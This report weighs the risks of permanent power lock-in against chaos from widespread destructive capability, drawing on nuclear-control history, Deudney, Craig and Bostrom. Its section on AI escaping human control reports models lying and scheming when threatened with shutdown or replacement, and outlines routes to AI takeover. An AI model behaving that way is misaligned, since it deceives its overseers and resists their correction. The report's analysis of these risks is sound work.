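# Whether the risks of lock-in and of chaos can be ranked or must be managed together

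## The two failures and what it would mean to rank them

People who study the long-run dangers of technology worry about two opposite failures. The first, usually called lock-in, is that somebody gains so much power that nobody can ever take it back. The second, which this report calls chaos, is that the power to destroy spreads so widely that nobody can restrain those who hold it. The worry goes back at least to the atomic bomb, and AI has intensified it, since a system that could help a state watch all its citizens could also help a small group build a weapon. Measures against one failure often seem to make the other more likely. Surveillance that may catch people building weapons could also help a tyrant, and a rule that keeps power dispersed to prevent tyranny may leave those people free to continue. Researchers disagree about how often this conflict is real and which danger should come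 first when it is.

### Lock-in, chaos and concentrated power

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Some definitions are stricter than others. Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), whose definition appears in *What is lock-in*, require only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of a lock-in research group sets the minimum at centuries, and admits that this is a bit vague.

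One example of lock-in would be a world government that runs its police and army with AI systems built to stay loyal to its founding constitution. Past regimes depended on people, whose loyalty wavers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments with no end date. A global government would also face no competing states, so its constitution could last an extremely long time.

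That government would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world government that voters could dissolve next year would be a singleton but would not be locked in. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, also in *What is lock-in*, therefore adds a condition: a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) locks in its values if they do not change over time.

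Lock-in does not need a ruler either. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models a group of people and AI systems who defer to one another's opinions. The outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of agents and the two lambdas measure the mutual trust between people and AI systems. When this quantity was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth, but when it was 1.1, all 15 simulated runs settled on a falsehood. The threshold is 1, so a group of 101 agents crosses it once both trust values pass 0.1, and a larger group needs less trust to cross it. This is a toy model of belief, far simpler than a regime with an army, but it is enough to show that spreading power widely does not rule out lock-in.

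Chaos is a disordered outcome in which many actors hold destructive power and no one can restrain or coordinate them. Suppose the knowledge and equipment for making a pandemic virus become cheap, and thousands of groups in a hundred countries acquire them. Most would never use them, but a few might, and no police force could find those few in time. Chaos in this sense can also occur without governments collapsing, because every state could be orderly at home and still be in an arms race that none of them can leave.

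Power concentration, the gathering of economic, political or military power in few hands, can lead to lock-in but is distinct from it. People often treat the two as one, which makes the conflict with chaos look sharper than it is. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a world that is already very unequal: the three richest men hold over a trillion dollars between them, and almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet more than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company accounts for even 1%. Power is unevenly spread, but people can still contest it.

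Concentrated power becomes lock-in when it can no longer be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The same test works for a president or a monopolist. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how American officials in the New Deal era used antitrust law to discipline concentrated private power as well as to make markets efficient. The firms were powerful, but the state could still act against them. A law that gives a regulator new powers therefore adds to concentration, but whether it adds to the risk of lock-in depends on who can later take those powers away.

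Neither failure is automatically an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three such endpoints: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even amid prosperity. Chaos threatens the first two most directly, and lock-in the third. But an engineered plague could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors able to rebuild, and a locked-in order could be mediocre or even decent. Calling either failure existential therefore requires a further argument about whether the damage would be permanent and what would be lost.

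### Two axes and a third attractor

At the TED conference in April 2025, the technology critic Tristan Harris presented the conflict as two axes (*The Narrow Path*, Harris 2025). Along the first, "Let It Rip", developers open-source AI, governments deregulate it, and every business and every 16-year-old gets the latest models. He expects this to cause chaos: floods of deepfakes, more fraud, attacks on infrastructure, and bad actors doing dangerous new things with biology. Along the second, "Lock It Down", regulation confines AI to a few trusted players, much as it does with dangerous biology laboratories. He expects this to lead to dystopia, with wealth and power held by a few companies or by a state that watches everyone. His dystopia is closer to power concentration than to lock-in, since he does not argue that it would last. He recommends a "narrow path" on which power comes with matching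 responsibility at every level.

His concrete proposals are milder than the picture suggests. Against chaos, he suggests restricting manipulative AI companions for children and making AI developers subject to product liability. Against dystopia, he suggests campaigning against pervasive surveillance and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. None of the four proposals plainly worsens the opposite failure, which counts in favour of his path but is also a reason to doubt that they test it. Product liability will not deter a person who wants to start a plague, and the measures that might, such as close monitoring of laboratories and computers, are the ones that make people fear dystopia.

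Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment about a stronger technology in *The Narrow Path*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology. Suppose everyone woke up with glasses that see through walls and clothing. Society could get used to living without privacy, line its houses with shielding, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep the only pairs. Daniel Barcay, one of the hosts, pointed out that if everyone has the glasses, burglars know which houses are empty, and if only the state has them, it can spy on anyone. Shielding reduces both dangers, because a lead-lined wall blocks the burglar's glasses and the policeman's. Whether AI has an equivalent defense is an important open question.

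Harris's picture has an earlier source. By 2021, Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes social theory on global risks, had argued that the world was drifting towards two "attractors", states into which a system tends to settle. Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) summarises them as oppression, exemplified by China's digital authoritarianism, and chaos, exemplified by the West's failure to regulate its markets. The same page describes Schmachtenberger as Harris's friend and mentor, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

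Schmachtenberger gave his reasoning at more length in a 2022 conversation, Neurohacker Collective's *Homegrown Humans*. He argues, roughly, that a society that fears central power relies on markets and on many separate countries, and that these fall into races to the bottom. If one side builds AI weapons, the others must build them too or lose. Incentives cannot stop such a race, because somebody will always gain enough from defecting. Only a deterrent can, which means a body able to stop a weapons programme by force. But a body with that much power looks uncheckable and attracts the people who most want power. Even if its founders were benevolent, somebody else could capture it. He concludes that catastrophe and dystopia are "the two things we have to simultaneously prevent", and he calls a society that avoids both a third attractor.

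The third attractor is a specification that still lacks a design. Schmachtenberger wants control mechanisms that nobody can capture or corrupt, but he concedes that nobody has yet proposed a system of governance that people would trust with the job, and he leaves the criteria for one beyond the scope of the conversation. The political scientist Daniel Deudney's "negarchy", an order held together by mutual restraints, is one attempt to design such a system. The claim that the cure for each failure drives a society into the other comes from a follower, Benjamin Life, whose paraphrase appears in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*. It summarizes the argument fairly but is stronger than the original, which leaves room for a cure that leads to neither failure.

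The two failures are linked in two ways, which have different policy implications. First, preventing chaos can lead to lock-in, as when a government builds surveillance to keep order and the surveillance becomes the instrument of permanent rule. In this case, there is a real trade-off between preventing one failure and preventing the other. Second, chaos itself may lead to lock-in. Aza Raskin, Barcay's co-host, says in the interview with Hammond that uncontrollable chaos would make a move to dystopia more likely. If he is right, preventing chaos also helps to prevent dystopia, and to that extent the two aims agree. Harris and Schmachtenberger assert links of these kinds without counting how many disorderly societies ended in tyranny, or how often a control measure outlived the danger that justified it. Some historical evidence on emergency powers bears on both links.

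### Outcomes, risks and measures

People who say that one danger "comes first" may be ranking any of three things. They may be ranking outcomes by how bad each would be if it happened, or risks by the probability of each outcome multiplied by its badness. Or they may be ranking measures by which to take next with the money and political will available. Ranking one of these does not settle how to rank the others.

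In an invented example, lock-in has a badness of 100 units and a 2% chance of happening this century, while chaos has a badness of 60 units and a 5% chance. Lock-in is the worse outcome, but chaos is the greater risk, since 5% of 60 is 3.0 and 2% of 100 is 2.0. A government must choose between two measures. Mass surveillance would cut the chance of chaos to 3% but raise the chance of lock-in to 3.5%. Protection for whistleblowers would cut the chance of lock-in to 1.6% and leave the chance of chaos unchanged.

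| Choice | Expected harm from lock-in | Expected harm from chaos | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mass surveillance | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The government should protect whistleblowers, even though this addresses the smaller risk. Surveillance addresses the larger risk but would leave the world worse off than doing nothing. A small change in the estimates could reverse this result. If surveillance raised the chance of lock-in only to 2.5%, its total would fall to 4.3, making it the best of the three choices. The two measures tie when surveillance adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of lock-in, and it is hard to imagine anyone estimating that increase that precisely. The calculation also leaves out any tendency of chaos to lead to lock-in, and including it would favour surveillance.

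Advice from 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference between ranking risks and ranking measures. The organization places extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing issues, but suggests that most people should keep the risk in mind for now and not work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

A dispute among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, involves the same distinction. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why many of them now talk more about dangers such as power concentration than about extinction. It argues that hardly anything done today will predictably affect the world in trillions of years, whereas preventing extinction in the next decade would. This argument is about measures, so it could succeed even if permanent tyranny were the worse outcome. The obvious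 reply is that preventing a tyranny would have equally lasting effects if the tyranny could really be permanent. The two sides therefore need to settle how durable a regime can be before they argue about which danger is worse.

### Four positions

Four answers to the conflict recur, and few writers hold any of them in a pure form.

The first position gives priority to preventing disorder. Its supporters would accept a serious risk of entrenched power to stop destructive capabilities from spreading. Bostrom comes closest to this. He argues that some inventions might make worldwide surveillance and policing necessary for survival, but his argument depends on such inventions existing.

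The second ranking puts preventing lock-in first, and would tolerate a good deal of disorder to keep any power removable. It is harder to name anyone who openly holds this view. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong forum post that maps research on the topic, argues that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before, even if engineers learn to make AI do what its operators want. The post calls for far more people to work on this, but it doesn't claim that preventing lock-in should take priority whenever it conflicts with preventing chaos.

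Hammond takes the third position, that the two risks trade off and each case must be settled separately. "There's always going to be these trade-offs," he says of technological change. He borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's idea of a narrow corridor between the power of the state and the power of society, and adds that AI strengthens both at once, since security agencies can collect more data and individuals gain the abilities of an intelligence agent. He thinks some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, and wants to debate its limits. People who take this position can always reach an answer, but they first have to decide how much of one risk to accept in exchange for less of the other, and those who disagree about that will disagree about every case.

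The fourth position is joint management, which means choosing measures by their effect on both risks at once, with limits on each. Schmachtenberger treats it as a goal. *The Digital Gorilla* is more specific about institutions. It combines oversight bodies that have subpoena power, legal duties for companies that deploy AI, competing open-source, public and private lines of development, and sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority to make decisions expires unless renewed. The paper treats its two policy objectives as equally legitimate and recommends that governments weigh them systematically, so it partly agrees with Hammond. The positions differ when no available measure keeps both risks within their limits. Hammond can still identify the lesser evil, while a joint manager has to loosen a limit or look for another measure, and in an emergency there may be no time to look.

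Anyone who claims that the two aims conflict in a given case has to show both that a measure against one risk raises the other and that no alternative would do the same good with less harm. In the case of the glasses, shielding might be such an alternative.

### AI that escapes human control

Harris points out that his own picture assumes people can control AI at all, which he doubts. By April 2025, he noted, researchers had seen models lie and scheme when told that they would be shut down or replaced. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, neither "Let It Rip" nor "Lock It Down" would describe the result very well, because people would no longer hold the power.

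A catastrophe may start in what looks like chaos and end in what looks like lock-in. Harris describes companies racing to reach AGI first, under competitive pressure that rewards shortcuts on safety, and Sienicki and Sienicki list competitive deployment among the routes to catastrophe. In one of their sequences, people transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of regaining it. If a single AI system held the control that people had lost, it would be a singleton with no human ruler. The result could also be extinction, or many AI systems that nobody coordinates.

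How an analyst classifies a risk can decide the ranking. If the earlier example also included a 3% chance of losing control of AI, with a badness of 100, that would add 3.0 units of expected harm. If the analyst counts this as chaos because racing caused it, chaos leads lock-in by 6.0 to 2.0. If the analyst counts it as lock-in because the result is permanent, lock-in leads by 5.0 to 3.0, even though the risks are the same. It is safer to count loss of control separately and to ask how each measure affects both the race and people's ability to take power back.

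## International control of nuclear weapons after 1945

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries accepted an international authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. Ever since, some people have argued that only a power above all states can prevent nuclear war, while others have argued that such a power could be as dangerous as the war.

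### The plan for an atomic authority

The offer grew out of a study by five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Historians usually call the study the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the official who oversaw it and the consultants' chairman. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, the idea most people had at the time, would fail. Making fuel for peaceful purposes and explosive for bombs involves many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to work out what a plant's owners intended. They cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want that job. Above all, countries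 that ran their own plants would suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, operate the mines and refineries, run the plants that produce material for bombs, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries, companies and universities could do almost everything else under licence, including running research reactors and, in time, power stations. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal whatever its owner intended. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to open it.

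The plan relied on a lucky fact of physics, that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that protection would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, a possibility that Bostrom later turned into a thought experiment. The plan also relied on "denaturing", which meant treating nuclear material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Denaturing was a less reliable safeguard, and within weeks of the plan's publication it had raised enough questions that General Leslie Groves convened scientists from the bomb project to assess how much safety it gave, according to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

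The consultants also considered the danger posed by the Authority itself. They wanted to leave as much work as possible in national and private hands, to avoid a centralisation that "might make the price of security seem too high". They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries according to a scheme written into the Authority's charter. The Authority would have at most a token military guard. If a country seized the plants on its soil, it would gain no lasting advantage, because other countries would have similar plants on theirs.

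The Acheson-Lilienthal plan is a good example of a measure that reduces the risks of both lock-in and chaos. An international authority without an army could hardly rule the world, and no country could get a monopoly on the bomb by seizing the authority's plants. But nobody would be able to stop a country from seizing them. Other countries would get early warning and then enter an arms race from a fairly even start, which is better than a surprise attack but is still an arms race.

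### Baruch's punishments and the Soviet refusal

The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the consultants' design but added fixed penalties for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence.

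Under the UN Charter, the Soviet Union or any of the other four great powers could veto a punishment. Baruch proposed removing that right in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls and punishments were working.

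Baruch held back less than some accounts of the plan suggest. His speech promised to release enough information immediately for others to understand the proposals, and more when the Authority came into being. Craig, however, writes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the United States would have released no material or information until inspection was complete. The delay in giving up the bombs was not new, since Acheson's committee had already left that date for the American government to decide. Baruch's larger change was to demand that great powers give up the ability to block their own punishment.

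Craig, a scholar of international relations at Cardiff University, explains why the Baruch Plan was hopeless. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, dismantle its atomic project and trust an organisation full of Western officials, all while the Americans kept their bombs. Stalin knew that Washington was aware of the Soviet project, so signing would have exposed his country to punishment it could not veto. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote at the end of 1946. Craig thinks Stalin would never have accepted the original version either. The introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, is more cautious, stating that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

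American leaders had their own doubts. Craig reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating too weak, and that the discovery of Soviet atomic spies made Truman's advisers more wary. Albert Einstein complained in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) that the United States had attached conditions the Soviet Union was determined to refuse, and could then blame the Russians for the failure. Craig goes further in an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), claiming that the plan's drafters quietly intended it to fail. If he is even partly right, the talks are weak evidence about whether international control could have worked.

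In the dispute over the plan, each government feared that the other would come out on top, rather than fearing a world tyranny in general. To Stalin, an authority that only the Americans could staff and back with force meant a *Pax Americana*, a peace kept by American dominance. The Americans saw the same arrangement as protection against an arms race. Whether a control measure concentrates power too much depends partly on who holds that power, and the two sides could not agree on who should.

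### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued bluntly for ending anarchy, was already writing an article about the bomb on 9 August 1945, the day of the attack on Nagasaki. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, predicted that a war in which both sides had atomic bombs would destroy every large city and leave small farming communities living as people had in the Dark Ages. He argued that preventing this would require an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and enough troops to protect both. He thought the plan utopian because neither the United States nor Russia would agree to it.

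Russell's second choice was for the United States to use its temporary lead to force disarmament on every country that would not join it in a close alliance, and "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He called this less desirable than a voluntary authority but preferable to the end of civilised life. Few writers have ranked the two dangers so openly. Russell preferred American domination to anarchy with atomic bombs, even at the risk of war.

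Scholars disagree about how far Russell was willing to risk war. Craig (2008) writes that Russell saw war on the Soviet Union as the only way to world government, which oversimplifies most of what Russell wrote. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traced Russell's statements chronologically and distinguished calls to attack from calls to threaten an attack. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell described an American war on Russia as something "which I should not dream of advocating". In public he proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control or fight. In a 1947 speech he thought it highly probable that the Soviet government would give way, and said that if it did not, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, also concludes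 that Russell wanted the threat to prevent a war, though Russell later misdescribed what he had said.

Some of Perkins's evidence is less flattering to Russell than his conclusion. In November 1947 Russell told Einstein privately that frightening Russia offered only a slender hope of peace. Nine days later he told a London audience that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce. In May 1948 he was still defending the ultimatum in a letter to Walter Marseille, but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Issuing an ultimatum while expecting the other side to refuse it is very close to advocating war. Perkins calls this version harsh and morally offensive.

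Still, the argument has some force. Russell believed that time to act was running out. In October 1947, the New Zealand news agency N.Z.P.A. reported his warning that a war fought after Russia had built up a store of bombs would leave western Europe as little more than a site for military outposts. As a rough calculation, suppose an early war would do a tenth of the harm of a later one, and that Stalin had an even chance of refusing the ultimatum. The expected harm from the threat is then 5% of the harm from a later war. If the threat would reliably prevent the later war, it looks worthwhile whenever the chance of that war is above 5%, and Russell thought the chance was far higher.

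Russell counted the risk of chaos in his calculation, but the early war might have been much worse than he supposed. Perkins accepts another scholar's finding that Russell had his facts wrong about whether the West could win a nuclear war against Russia at that time. Russell also left out most of the risk of lock-in, because he treated the victory as safe. In a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, he said that the Western alliance should impose itself on the world and keep its unique power "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity". He gave no date for that and no way to tell when it had happened. He did say in 1945 that the world government should be democratic, and he would have let countries keep socialism if they wanted it. But an alliance with all the bombs could ignore those conditions, and nobody could force it to comply.

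Others who feared anarchy as much as Russell did drew different practical conclusions. Einstein also wanted world government, but Blitz has shown from Einstein's notes on one of Russell's articles that the two men disagreed in 1947 about the part each great power should play and what to do first. Hans Morgenthau, the leading theorist of power politics in postwar America, decided around 1960 that only a world state could remove the danger of nuclear war. In Craig's account, Morgenthau ruled out both surrender and conquest, so he could recommend only arms control, diplomacy and waiting for the Cold War to end.

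### Deudney's theory of mutual restraint

Deudney thinks the choice between anarchy and a world ruler is a false one. He reasons that people need protection from deadly violence, whether it comes from a foreign army or their own government. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he therefore argues that security means avoiding both extremes, anarchy, where there is no authoritative order, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination to a ruler. John Locke, whom Deudney quotes in an earlier article, had similarly thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men.

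Anarchy is dangerous when people can do one another great violence, a condition Deudney (2016) calls "violence interdependence" in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*. Two peoples armed with spears on either side of an ocean can do without a common government because they can barely hurt each other. As weapons improve, violence interdependence spreads over a larger area, and that whole area needs common restraints. Industrial war overwhelmed states the size of France or Germany and favoured continental powers like the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear missiles then made even those powers too small to protect their citizens, and the area that needs restraint became the whole planet.

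In the past, groups often left anarchy through conquest, when one became stronger than its neighbours and absorbed them into a larger state. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but block this route, because a country can now destroy its rivals far more easily than it can occupy them. There is also no enemy outside the Earth to frighten countries into uniting.

His alternative is negarchy, a system of mutual restraint with nobody in charge of everyone. His main historical example is the United States before the Civil War, which he examined in *The Philadelphian system* (1995). From 1787 to 1861 the Union lacked the monopoly on legitimate force that would have made it fully a state, but its members had given up too much autonomy to be independent countries. Each state had an equal vote in the Senate, which James Madison described as a means of preserving its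 remaining sovereignty. Such arrangements gave the states some protection from one another and from the centre.

The American Union's system of mutual restraint lasted 74 years before breaking down in a civil war, which produced a much stronger central government. A nuclear version would have to avoid breaking down even once. The restraints that protected the states also protected slavery within them. Mutual restraint can keep a ruler from taking over and still make a bad arrangement very hard to change.

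In his book, Deudney suggests dividing the power to fire nuclear weapons. Luis Cabrera, who interviewed him, described a version in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release it only when certain conditions had been met. A president could not then start a nuclear war alone, and the agency, with no missiles of its own, would have little power beyond a veto. The plan is much less frightening than a world army, but it works only if states cannot bypass the codes or build new weapons in secret, and a country under attack would have to trust the agency to release its part in time.

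The older worry about world government is that nobody could overthrow it if it became tyrannical. Immanuel Kant pointed out that other countries can sometimes remove a tyrant, and that people can flee to them. Under a world tyranny, there would be no other countries to do either. Deudney replies, as summarized in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, that governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreign threats to point to. This advantage is real but limited, because a government can also justify repression by claiming to have enemies at home, and a world authority looking for hidden bombs would have many people to suspect.

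### Craig's objection

Craig thinks that Deudney's middle way would become one of the alternatives it is meant to avoid. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a country with even a few could defy an authority that had none. So the authority would need enough power to disarm every country and make sure that none rearmed. Craig thinks only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war could do this. He calls Deudney's fear that such a state might become a tyranny perfectly justifiable, but he would create the state first and then look for ways to prevent that.

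Craig also asks who would run Deudney's system. Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry have argued elsewhere for an American-led effort to spread liberal institutions, and Craig believes only the United States could lead the building of a liberal world order. Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did in 1946. The countries inside would then have to keep their own weapons, under central command, in case of a war with those outside, which Craig says is basically the world we already have.

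In the 2016 interview, Deudney had already answered the general claim that only a world state will do, arguing that a world government need not be a world state. It could grow out of arms control, as countries accept restraints that become harder and harder to ignore, cut their arsenals and make them slower to use. He admitted that the open question was whether this could go "far enough and fast enough" to avoid a catastrophe, and he thought the world was then moving in the wrong direction. Inoguchi (2008), in an otherwise admiring review of Deudney's book, raised the same difficulty, writing that Deudney does not make clear how the world would get to his system without a good deal of violence or hierarchy.

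Craig is right about the hardest case, in which a large country secretly keeps 50 warheads. A veto over other countries' launch codes would not disarm that country. Disarming it would require a body with overwhelming force, and no country could easily resist a body that can overwhelm Russia or the United States. The risks of lock-in and chaos trade off here, and spreading the plants around the world or splitting the codes will not change that.

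But Craig's objection that the great powers would refuse applies even more strongly to his own proposal. A government that will not share its launch codes is unlikely to surrender its whole arsenal to a world state, and Craig can only hope that fear of nuclear war will make the great powers compromise. Deudney's restraints have the advantage that countries can adopt them one at a time. Two rivals can agree to keep fewer missiles on alert without settling who would govern the world, and they will be somewhat safer even if they never agree on anything else.

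### The record since 1949

Rival nuclear powers have existed for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, without a nuclear war between them or a world government. This counts against Russell, who thought that war was only a matter of time, but less than it might seem, because a fairly dangerous system can also survive for 77 years. The table is based on the assumption that the annual chance of nuclear war has been constant and will remain so.

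| Chance of war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | over 99% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 5%, the absence of such a war since 1945 would be unlikely. A yearly risk of 1% is consistent with the record, but it would make war in the coming century more likely than not. The record is therefore good evidence against Russell's view that a war was likely soon, but poor evidence that the present arrangement can last. The risk has also varied over time, and a single crisis with a one-in-five chance of war would carry as much risk as about 22 years at 1%. Craig (2008) points out that the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, on an issue that did not bear on the basic security of either. The record may also make the system look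 safer than it is, since there might be few people left to study it if that crisis had ended in a full-scale war.

Craig takes nuclear near misses as evidence that deterrence, the fear of retaliation, can fail if a warning system breaks down or a leader panics. Someone more confident in deterrence could reply that leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 stepped back because they were frightened, as deterrence intends. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was so confident in deterrence that he opposed efforts to stop more countries getting the bomb. His view holds only if every new nuclear government is as careful as the old ones and every warning system is reliable enough.

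It is also unclear what has kept the peace. Craig credits the fear of retaliation, and says that international institutions restrain the nuclear states no more than they did 60 years earlier. Deudney gives more weight to arms control, which he sees as the beginning of mutual restraint. Deterrence and arms control have operated together for most of the period, so nobody can say with much confidence how the world would have fared with only one of them. Russell and Craig prefer a world authority with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but none has ever existed. We therefore have only arguments about the danger it would pose, compared with 77 years of experience with the danger of not having one.

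## Universal surveillance and global governance in Bostrom's vulnerable world

The plan for an atomic authority relied on nobody being able to make a bomb without uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Guarding the mines would then have been useless, and he thinks civilisation could have survived only under very harsh policing, if at all. He built a general argument about technology on this example. The argument gives a serious reason for building a world surveillance state, but it is more limited than the plea for one that many readers take it to be.

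### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

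The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard realises that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. If he keeps quiet, other physicists will discover this themselves, but to persuade them to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. A ban on physics would set thousands of students guessing what the government was hiding. In the optimistic version, governments might respond to the first explosions in cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

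According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, roughly the present one, has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop nearly every serious crime. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, so a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

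Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu, but it is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he thinks a loss of that size could already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

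People could rebuild after a loss at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so accepting his hypothesis at that threshold does not show that preventing devastation should take priority over avoiding lock-in. To justify that priority, one would have to argue either that the disaster would be worse (Bostrom mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes) or that the measures against it would be unlikely to end in lasting tyranny.

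### Four types of vulnerability

The easy bomb is an example of a type 1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Whether a technology counts depends on both how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably escape destruction. If they could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

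In type 2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and so retaliate after any attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, and each would have had to fear that the other was about to strike. In this "safe first strike" case, bombs are no easier to make than in reality.

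Type 2b involves many people who each do a little damage that adds up to disaster. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might be facing warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. No single driver or farmer would cause the disaster, and each would still have a reason to keep emitting.

Type 0 is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere might have ended life on Earth in 1945. Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into "strange matter", an outcome physicists consider extremely unlikely. Fully coordinated governments would have approved the same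 experiment, so this kind of accident would not be chaos in the sense of a failure to coordinate.

### The four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two can offer only partial protection.

Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom instead supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order matters, because a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the plague. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for nuclear bombs becoming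 easier to build. But if attack has a lasting advantage over defence, this approach only delays the danger.

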